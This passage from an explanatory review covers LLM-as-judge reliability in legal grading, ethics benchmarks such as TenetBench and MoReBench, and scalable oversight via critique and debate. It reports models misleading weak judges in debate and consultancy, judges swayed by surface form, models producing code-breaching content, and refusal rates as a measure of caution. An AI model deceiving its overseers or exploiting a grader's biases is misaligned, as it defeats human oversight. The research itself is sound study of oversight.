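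Suppose each attorney is right on 91% of the criteria and their mistakes are unrelated. Two attorneys will then agree on about 84%, close to the real figure, and the majority will be right on almost 98%. A judge that is also right on 91% will agree with the majority on about 89%. It will seem 5 points better than the attorneys only because it was compared with their majority, while they were compared with each other. The three real judges scored slightly below 89%, so the results fit judges that are about as accurate as one attorney, or slightly less.

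This is still a good result for something so much cheaper than an attorney. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority verdict on 86.7% of whole answers, compared with a human baseline of 87.9%. But that is only 39 of 45 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 94%. The results are also too close to rank the three judges, since the difference between 87.4% and 86.5% is three criteria out of 341.

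Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because its errors were more balanced than Gemini's. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, while Gemini wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%. When one failed criterion is enough to fail an answer, a strict judge can make every model look much worse than it is.

They included only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Their results support using a language model judge to check whether a memo cites the right rule on part payment, but don't cover advice on whether suing Carter is worth the trouble.

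### Inside the range of human marks

German case solutions leave more room for disagreement. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini grade 45 of them using a reference solution and ten general criteria. There were three solutions to each of 15 exam tasks, one written by a person unaided, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five also graded each solution without knowing where it came from.

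The judge's marks correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of .60. Its marks typically differed from that average by 10.8 points out of 100. The highest and lowest reviewer marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average, so the researchers conclude that the judge falls within the range of human disagreement.

These two distances measure different things, but a rough calculation supports the conclusion. If reviewers' marks follow a normal distribution, a gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest of three means that a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from their average, which is farther than the judge was.

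Agreement was weaker on the model-written solutions, with a correlation of .64. This matters because benchmarks mostly grade model output. The judge was also checked with a replacement test, which leaves out one reviewer at a time and measures whether the judge matches the others about as well as that reviewer did. Unlike the comparison in Legal Research Bench, this test applies the same standard to the judge and the human. The judge passed against three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions, but against none on the model-written ones. All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse on the model-written solutions.

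The fall from three to none may exaggerate the problem. The judge counts as able to replace a reviewer only if the result is statistically significant, which was harder to reach for model-written solutions because each reviewer graded only about nine of them, half as many as the human-written ones. Even the three out of five is uncertain. With so few reviewers, the true share that the judge could replace might be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

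The judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different method from the reference solution's. The second disagreement suggests the judge may wrongly fail defensible alternatives.

*LexRubric* tested its judge, Qwen3.6-27B, against three legal experts on 50 questions. The judge and an expert agreed on 79.4% of the yes-or-no criteria, with a kappa of .589. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to say whether a human could have done better. When ranking six models by score, the judge put about 90% of the pairs in the same order as an expert did. Other LLM judges matched its order on about 99% of pairs, but that comparison covered all 18 models, including some very weak ones that were easy to place.

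### High marks for failed judgments

The clearest failure of a language model as a grader comes from the Polish exam for lawyers who want to join the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. Candidates must write a judgment, and the pass mark is 50 out of 100. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write judgments under exam conditions. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded them, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

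| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found errors that would have disqualified all three judgments. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided. Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1's dealt with a legal problem that wasn't in the case. GPT-4o missed many of these weaknesses, and its comments were more about the surface of the text. Its marks for the three judgments were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's were 29 points apart.

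The committee itself was impressed at first because the judgments looked professionally drafted, and it noticed the faults only on closer reading. For the two stronger models, the judge's marks for style were close to the committee's, so its inflated totals came almost entirely from its marks for substance.

Three judgments on one case, graded by one model, show that a judge can have the right criteria and the right legal analysis and still pass work with fatal errors, but they can't show how often this happens. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the result is also weak evidence of how the best current judges would do.

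### The reading that no judge gave

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave their 15 Thai bar-exam answers to 26 LLM judges. The three examiners had disagreed about the answers that left out a statutory exception. A gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10, while B and C gave them 6 to 8.

The researchers grouped the judges by their average mark on three of the disputed answers. Twenty-two were in or near B and C's range, and three fell between that range and A's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to A, averaging 2.33, but its marks were not consistently in A's range. No judge reproduced A's reading, although the 26 came from many developers and varied widely in size and price.

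The usual validation would hide this. A researcher who chooses the judge that agrees best with the examiners as a group will choose one that grades like B and C, because a judge that graded like A would look inaccurate. Three leading models agreed with each other much better than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .77 against .36, but only because they all left out the minority view.

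This evidence comes from three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner, so it doesn't establish that model judges side with the majority on legal disputes in general. The examiners were reading the same answer differently, so the evidence also doesn't show whether model judges accept a candidate's own defensible alternative.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses three judges from different developers. It cites a study of German scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with experts, measured by weighted kappa, by up to .15 over the best single model. But pooling models, like averaging human graders, doesn't remove a bias they all share, so adding a twenty-seventh judge to the Thai panel would probably not introduce the other reading.

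### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), LLM judges became popular in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that strong ones agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. Researchers soon documented biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, and text the judges had written themselves.

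In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) checked how far these findings still hold. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, the newest released in March 2026, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two chat answers people preferred. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs in which one is labelled better.

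On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The highest kappa was only .511, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with people 84.9% of the time. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. An 85% agreement rate gives a kappa of .70 if there are two equally common verdicts, and .78 if there are three. Ties probably explain much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so a judge that handles ties badly scores lower only on kappa. Whatever the cause, a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench is much less accurate than that figure suggests.

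Judges that did well on one benchmark also didn't always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth on JudgeBench. This is partly because kappa ranged only from .376 to .511 on MT-Bench, so small differences moved a judge several places. On JudgeBench it ranged from .271 to .875. GPT-4o, the judge in the Polish experiment, scored .309 on JudgeBench, compared with .606 for GPT-5.4 and .875 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer judge might have caught more of the errors in the Polish judgments, though JudgeBench doesn't test legal grading.

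Some judges were very consistent but still favoured answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when given the same pair again, with a reliability of .992. But when given every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of .988 and a split of about 62 to 38, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced. Swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench in the new study, compared with 25% to 50% in earlier studies.

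By the researchers' measure, the judges' preference for longer answers has almost disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below .011 for all 21 judges, so length explained at most about a hundredth of one percent of the variation in verdicts. Studies from around 2023 put the effect of length and style at 20% to 40%. The new result comes from one benchmark and one prompt, and the researchers switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so judges may still favour longer answers in other set-ups.

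A language model judge may also agree with people for reasons other than the quality of the content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, such as their length and formatting, and reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore match many of the votes from surface form alone.

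The same researchers tested whether judges notice a change in meaning. They edited scientific claims, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by turning "may improve" into a confident assertion. Human annotators confirmed which edits changed the correct verdict. On average, seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more certain. If models that grade legal memos have the same weakness, they might give similar marks to a memo that says the client probably has a claim and one that says Carter has no defence.

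It is less clear how much judges still favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions later work that links this preference to the judge's familiarity with the text, so judges could also favour familiar writing from other models. Drozdov and colleagues report no such leniency, on the grounds that each of their judges agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own developer's models. But leniency towards those answers would also lower agreement, so this doesn't rule it out.

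### Checks that make a judge more useful

The most useful check on a model judge is to have experts grade a sample of the same kind of answers it will grade, and to count its false accepts and false rejects separately. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, but it accepted 62.1% of the answers while the raters accepted 72.0%. It rejected 15% of the answers that the raters considered correct, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted 3% of those that the raters considered wrong.

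An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the judge's overall score:

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false accept rate) / (1 − false accept rate − false reject rate)

If this judge passes 50% of a new model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.50 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.032 − 0.15), or about 57%. The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new model's answers as on the old ones. That assumption needs checking because BenGER's results were weaker on model-written solutions, and Nagl cites evidence that a model update can change how strict a judge is.

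The sample must also contain enough bad answers. A judge that rejects all 30 bad memos in a test could still accept almost 10% of bad memos overall. If it rejects all 300 in a larger test, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Where experts consider several marks defensible, the evaluator should record all of them, because accepting only one would penalise a judge for a legitimate reading.

When a language model compares two memos, the evaluator can run the comparison twice, once in each order. If the model picks whichever memo comes first both times, its verdict depends on position, and the evaluator can count the pair as a tie or send it to a person. This removes the effect of order but not a preference for polished writing, because the same memo is more polished in either order.

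Repeating the same judgment shows how much the verdict varies by chance, but Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found that a consistent verdict can be falsely reassuring. Judges that checked AI-written personnel documents gave the same yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time. But when they had to count words, their counts often changed from run to run, and in the worst case only about 19% of their explanations matched. Shergadwala recommends using a program for anything a program can count. An evaluator can also require the judge to quote the passage that earns each point and use a program to confirm that the passage exists, though a person may still need to check that the judge interpreted it correctly.

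Human review is most valuable where an error would do the most damage. For an exam, this includes marks near the pass line and answers that take an unexpected route. For Carter's memo, it would be the advice on whether the claim is still in time, since a mistake there could leave the client unable to recover any of the debt. A reviewer should also check a random sample of answers that passed comfortably. GPT-4o gave the failed Polish judgments high marks, so reviewing only the cases that are difficult for the judge could miss similar errors.

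Such review can use up much of the saving. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined marks were as accurate as human grading. Nagl also recommends that examiners form their own view before they see the judge's mark, because second graders tend to move towards a mark they have already seen.

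## How is ethical writing evaluated?

Researchers test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. This is harder for ethical dilemmas because experts have no agreed specification of a good answer. In response, evaluators have measured whether an answer fits a written code, whether people agree with it, how good its reasoning is, and whether the model is consistent across similar cases.

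### One dilemma, measured four ways

In an invented dilemma, a bus driver tells his doctor that he had a seizure at home. He intends to keep driving, and he asks the doctor to keep quiet because he would lose his job if the licensing authority found out. The doctor asks two AI models, "Should I report him?"

Model A answers no. The driver spoke in confidence, so the doctor should urge him to stop driving but tell nobody.

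Model B's answer is yes. A seizure at the wheel could kill passengers who never agreed to the risk. Losing his job would hurt the driver, and other patients might start hiding their symptoms, but nobody can undo a death. The doctor should give him a day to report himself first.

Suppose the doctor's professional code forbids disclosure without the patient's consent and makes no exception for danger to others.

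| Measure | What the evaluator finds | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the code | Reporting the driver would breach it | A |
| Agreement with people | 80 of 100 people surveyed would report him | B |
| Quality of reasoning | Only B considers the passengers, the driver's job and other patients | B |
| Consistency | Asked "Should I keep quiet?", both models answer yes, so B contradicts itself | A |

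To pick an overall winner, an evaluator has to decide how much each measure counts, and that decision can settle the dilemma in advance. For example, someone who cares most about the code will prefer silence in every case like this one. The last measure also describes the model more than the answer, since a doctor who saw only B's first reply would find nothing inconsistent in it.

### Checking an answer against a professional code

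A code of ethics provides part of the missing specification, because it records how a profession has already settled some questions. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models help people break such codes. It uses fifteen Russian-language codes, including those for notaries, auditors and nurses. A language model invented workplace situations for each suitable clause. For each situation, it wrote one request that conflicts with the clause and one that is legitimate. The benchmark has 3,433 of these pairs.

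A model judge reads the clause, the situation, the request and the answer. It records separately whether the answer does what the user wanted, whether its content conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns. An answer that conflicts with the clause counts as a breach even if it comes with a warning.

The judge's verdicts on whether an answer broke the clause agreed closely with the final human labels (kappa = .839). Both the judge and the annotators had seen notes on how each request was meant to threaten the clause, which may have raised their agreement. In a separate test, Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that the judge had marked as breaches and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge no longer marked 91.3% of them as breaches, so its verdicts depended mostly on the clause and not on a general impression that the answer was bad.

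Eleven of the fourteen model set-ups produced conflicting content for more than 60% of the conflicting requests. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, avoiding a conflict 84.9% of the time, and a small Qwen model did worst at 11.8%. Of the 551 answers that warned the user without refusing, 400 still contained the conflicting text. The eleven weaker set-ups avoided a conflict half as often when the clause imposed a duty as when it prohibited something. A request to breach a duty can look like ordinary editing because it often asks for a text that leaves something out, such as a client statement that gives totals where the code requires separate items.

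The ranking mainly reflects how often each model refuses. Across models, refusals that avoided a conflict ranged from 0.7% to 66.3% of answers, while answers that did the task without breaking the clause ranged only from 9.7% to 22.6%. Anichkov and colleagues therefore withdraw the broader claim that they measured conformity with professional codes, and say the ranking is closer to a measure of caution. That caution was at least selective, since Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of 279 conflicting requests but only 7 of the 279 legitimate ones paired with them.

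A professional code of ethics lets an evaluator name the exact rule an answer broke, and the profession can dispute or change that rule, whereas open dilemmas provide no such rule. But a benchmark based on a code leaves most of the code out. One reader reviewed 745 clauses and found that a text alone could breach only 155, about one in five. A duty to keep one's training up to date, for example, depends on what the professional does. About a third of the clauses contained no rule.

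The method also cannot show whether a clause is right. In the bus driver's case, a judge that followed the clause perfectly would fail Model B, although many doctors might think the clause needs an exception. If another clause required doctors to protect the public, the two would conflict, and an evaluator would have to decide which should take priority.

### Asking people which advice they prefer

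Early studies of AI moral advice compared it with that of ordinary people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues collected explanations from 68 undergraduates of why ten acts were or were not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired one of the best student answers with GPT-4's first answer. They then asked 286 US adults to compare the pairs on ten qualities, without telling them that a machine had written half of the answers.

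GPT-4 did better than the student on seven qualities, including fairness and trustworthiness, and did not differ significantly on the other three. Participants agreed more with GPT-4 than with the student more often than the reverse, by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's answers were also longer, with an average of 405 characters compared with 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style.

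Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times' advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more nuanced. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings because the column's questions are difficult.

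The raters were members of the public, who might miss subtle mistakes, and GPT-4o might have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after the release of their GPT-4 model, and recruited 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as MBA students and members of the public. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that its style would be similar to his.

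Participants found advice from both sources about equally useful when rating one piece at a time, but they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time when they had to choose.

| Judges | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |

Only the public's preference was statistically significant on its own. Just 11 of the experts made these choices, and their result is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the study provides little evidence about which advice experts would prefer.

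### Is the preferred advice better?

Preferences are some evidence of quality when nobody can look up the right answer. Readers can notice an unfair assumption or a missing alternative in the reasons given. Experts may notice more, but they can still disagree about the conclusion.

But people judge advice by its source as well as its quality. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues labelled each piece of advice with its source for some participants but not for others. Participants preferred the human's advice 53.2% of the time when they knew the source and 46.3% when they did not. The advice was the same, so the labels alone shifted the preference by about 7 percentage points. Another group picked an adviser before seeing any advice, and 72.6% chose a human.

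Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed an AI had made, whether or not one had. This is weaker evidence of bias, because participants may have guessed "AI" when they disagreed. The study also used old models, from the GPT-3.5 family.

Blind comparisons remove the label, but raters still can't penalise an omission they don't notice. If most of them never think about whether other patients will hide their symptoms, an answer about the bus driver that ignores this will seem complete. An answer that repeats a common opinion may also please more readers than one that gives good reasons to change it. These studies therefore show that people find AI advice about as convincing as a well-known ethicist's, which matters for how much they will rely on it. The studies don't show that the advice is equally sound.

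### Grading the reasons

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that only check whether a model predicts people's verdicts. A model might predict that most people would report the driver but not recognise why it matters that he carries passengers. They propose examining whether a model identifies the morally relevant facts, weighs them appropriately, explains why they matter, reaches a coherent judgement, and recognises when it needs more information.

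*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades reasoning on a much larger scale, with 1,000 scenarios. In about 59% of them, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat a friend's unappealing dinner to spare the friend's feelings. In the rest, the model must choose its own action, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

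Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, an average of 23 per scenario, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The criteria cover five dimensions. The table gives the average share of criteria that fourteen models satisfied in 2025, counting a negative criterion as satisfied if the model avoided the fault.

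| Dimension | What the criteria look for | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 53.6% |
| Logical process | How the considerations interact and which should prevail | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | The available actions and their implications | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |

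The harmlessness score may be high partly because a model can satisfy a negative criterion by saying nothing. The largest model in a family often did not score highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write out more of their steps, which gives the grader more to credit. Scores barely correlated with results on well-known tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

The percentages are based on the models' written chains of thought, or on summaries where the developer hides the original, so they go beyond behaviour-only evaluation. They are a poor guide to the quality of the answers, since scores for reasoning and for final responses correlated at only .21 across the models, or .47 after correcting for length.

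### Whether the rubrics favour one side

A rubric for disputed questions should not reward one defensible conclusion over another. To test this, Chiu and colleagues had two groups of experts write good essays on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two groups' essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics do not favour either line of reasoning.

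The test could hardly have found a difference between the two groups' average scores, even if the rubrics favoured one conclusion, because the first group's side was assigned at random in each dilemma. Suppose every rubric gave 0.70 to an essay for one conclusion and 0.38 to an equally good essay for the other. Each group would defend the favoured side about half the time, so both would average about 0.54. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would be more informative, especially if the researchers also recorded which side most people favour.

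The benchmark is not completely neutral between moral theories either, because its "logical process" criteria reward explaining how competing considerations interact. Someone who believes that a promise of confidentiality rules out disclosure, whatever the consequences, might refuse to weigh the promise against the passengers' safety and lose points for it.

Chiu and colleagues separately tested whether models can reason within a given theory, using 30 scenarios for each of five theories. Models averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on happiness. They averaged 58.0% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% for Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. The researchers describe this as partiality towards the first two theories, but the models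 were told which theory to use, so the scores measure how well they applied it, not which one they favour. Some theories may also have had harder scenarios or stricter rubrics.

### Do low scores mean poor moral reasoning?

Zhu and Lazar (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026) argue that MoReBench underestimates models because an essay that follows one line of argument will naturally leave out some of the points on a philosopher's list. They therefore gave eleven models the philosophers' own task, writing a rubric for each of the benchmark's 500 public dilemmas. They also compared three leading models with four small ones on a sample of 100 dilemmas.

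In that sample, the leading models' rubrics covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content in the human rubrics, while their ordinary answers scored 68.2% to 71.9%. This suggests the models could identify many considerations they left out of their answers. But the four small models' rubrics covered 81.2% to 86.2%, although their answers scored only 53.5% to 58.4%. Either small models also know most of what matters in these dilemmas, or covering a rubric this way is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Either way, good coverage is weak evidence that a model can build a sound argument.

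The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 only in the human ones. About 45% of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly. They acknowledge that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

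They challenge the low scores most directly by questioning the wording of the human criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score for thirteen models' answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

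This result is hard to interpret, as an invented criterion for the bus driver's case shows. The original might be "Explains that the passengers' safety matters more than the driver's job", and the rewritten version "Considers both the passengers' safety and the driver's job". The rewritten version is fairer because it no longer fails an answer that weighs the two differently, but it is also easier because an answer can pass by mentioning both without weighing them.

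The results fit both explanations. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, as one would expect if the old criteria were too narrow for all of them. But Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the new version, compared with 89.9 for GPT-5.4 and 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Scores this close suggest that the new version may have lost the criteria that distinguished careful reasoning from a list. People would need to compare the old and new criteria to find out, but models did both the rewriting and the review.

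Zhu and Lazar's study weakens the case that low MoReBench scores show that models overlook what matters morally, but it does not establish that models reason well. Zhu and Lazar say that judging whether a recommendation follows from the reasons requires a different kind of test, and that without human answers to the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad. The closest comparison is the philosophers' essays from the neutrality test, which also scored far below perfect even though they were written to be good.

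### Good verdicts and good reasons

An excellent argument on one dilemma may not show that a model will handle the next one well. In a *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, therefore distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Co-author Joshua May helps explain the distinction in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

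Models have read so much human writing about ethics that they can imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. For example, a model could repeat the standard arguments about confidentiality even where they do not apply.

Haas and colleagues recommend dilemmas that models are unlikely to have seen. They also suggest changing some facts and asking again, much as a tester can change the debtor's name or payment in the memo about Carter. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. These tests use only the model's outputs, but they require many of them.

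Models have often changed their answers when nothing relevant had changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgement. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which four models favoured inaction more than 285 people did. The models also tended to answer "no" even when two versions of a question were logically identical. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so current models may do better.

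A newer study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), reports more encouraging results. Researchers added morally irrelevant changes to scenarios and asked eight models to list the relevant features. The changes affected how many features the models listed but hardly affected their content. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a model can list the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

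Some researchers doubt that "competence" is the right word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Someone evaluating a single memo can leave that question open, but a hospital that plans to rely on a model for thousands of decisions needs to know whether the model will respond to the right facts in cases nobody has checked.

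Evaluators cannot determine which values a model should apply by changing the facts of a case. Haas and colleagues note that moral norms vary between cultures and professions, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Evaluators in two countries could agree that a model responds to the right facts about the bus driver and still disagree about whether the doctor should report him.

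## How can someone grade work they could not have done?

The clerk who checks the lawyer's deadline function doesn't need to know how to program, because the function passes if it returns the right dates. A legal memo can't be tested this way. A reader who doesn't know that a debtor's note can stop a part payment from restarting the six-year limitation period will see nothing wrong with a memo that ignores Carter's note. A lawyer who knows this rule may not have time to read the client's records.

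Researchers call this problem scalable oversight when the work comes from an AI system that may be better at the task than the people supervising it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. People who don't understand the science can't tell whether the report is correct, so he argues that they need help from AI to judge it.

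### Does a good judge have to be a good solver?

*S2J* (2025), a study of language models built to grade answers, also finds the link that Nagl reports between answering a question and judging answers to it. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, and models that solved equally well judged about equally well. But the models often misjudged answers to problems they could solve, so knowing how to do a task does not guarantee good grading.

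Averages like these show that better solvers tend to be better judges, but not that a judge is more accurate on the questions it can answer itself. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) proposes a question-by-question test of this.

The evidence from legal essays is limited. In the Thai bar-exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, eight of the models that graded essays also took the exam. Those with lower scores, if anything, graded more like the majority of the examiners, but the correlation of −.34 is not statistically significant with eight models.

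### Having a model point out the flaws

Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it, so in a method called critique, a model points out possible flaws for a person to check. A reader may never think to look at Carter's payment record, but if a model points out that his note says "This settles the matter", the reader can check the record in a minute and ask a lawyer whether the note changes the advice.

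*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in written answers. People who saw the criticisms found more flaws of every severity than those who didn't, though the biggest increase was in minor ones. They took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more flaws to write down.

People with help based most of their criticisms on the model's, and they edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms they used. That could mean the model's criticisms were good or that people accepted them too readily. People with help also gave the answers lower ratings, but these were not necessarily more accurate. The researchers had trained the model on data from the same pool of people, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

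In OpenAI's later experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the code. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew what a good critic should find. They recorded separately whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it included nitpicks or invented bugs. A single score would have hidden the trade-off between these qualities, since a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one with two correct but trivial complaints.

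A programmer can often expose a bug that a critic invented by running the code. Ruling out an invented flaw in a legal memo, such as a claim that a later court overruled *Ames v. Doyle*, may take an afternoon of research, and a reader who trusts the critic instead will reject a good memo. Progress in AI may not make critique easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that earlier research found larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

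### Two models argue before a judge

A critic may be wrong, so in *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting the other side reply. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which model wins.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a model that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes it, and the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Debate was meant as a way to train models, which could then answer questions without a debate.

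Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a software supplier can cancel its contract over an unpaid invoice. The contract is 90 pages long, and a manager with no legal training has to judge the answer. One model argues that the supplier can cancel. It quotes clause 14, which allows cancellation if "an undisputed invoice" stays unpaid for 60 days, and this invoice has been unpaid for 75 days.

The other model replies that the hospital did dispute the invoice. Under clause 2, a written objection within 30 days is enough, and the hospital sent an email on day 12. The first model responds that the email only complained about slow service. The other model then quotes the email's last line, "We do not accept the March charge."

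The manager probably would not have found clause 2 without help, but can read one sentence and see that it counts against the charge. If the first model had been the only adviser, nothing would have prompted it to mention clause 2.

### Judges who could not read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The judges saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

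| Judges | Correct without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In consultancy, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. The same judge would score 90% with an adviser that is right 90% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy in such experiments may therefore be larger than its advantage over an ordinary AI assistant.

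These judges also lacked information rather than skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the judge could not see a source article, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it did not beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from the quotations.

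Kenton and colleagues also let models choose which answer to defend. A judge with one adviser was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or wrong answer. In a debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with one adviser.

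### What newer trials found

Elasky and colleagues removed the handicap on the single adviser. In their 2026 experiments, a model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its own answer, either alone or against a critic that could agree with it. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged whether the answer was correct.

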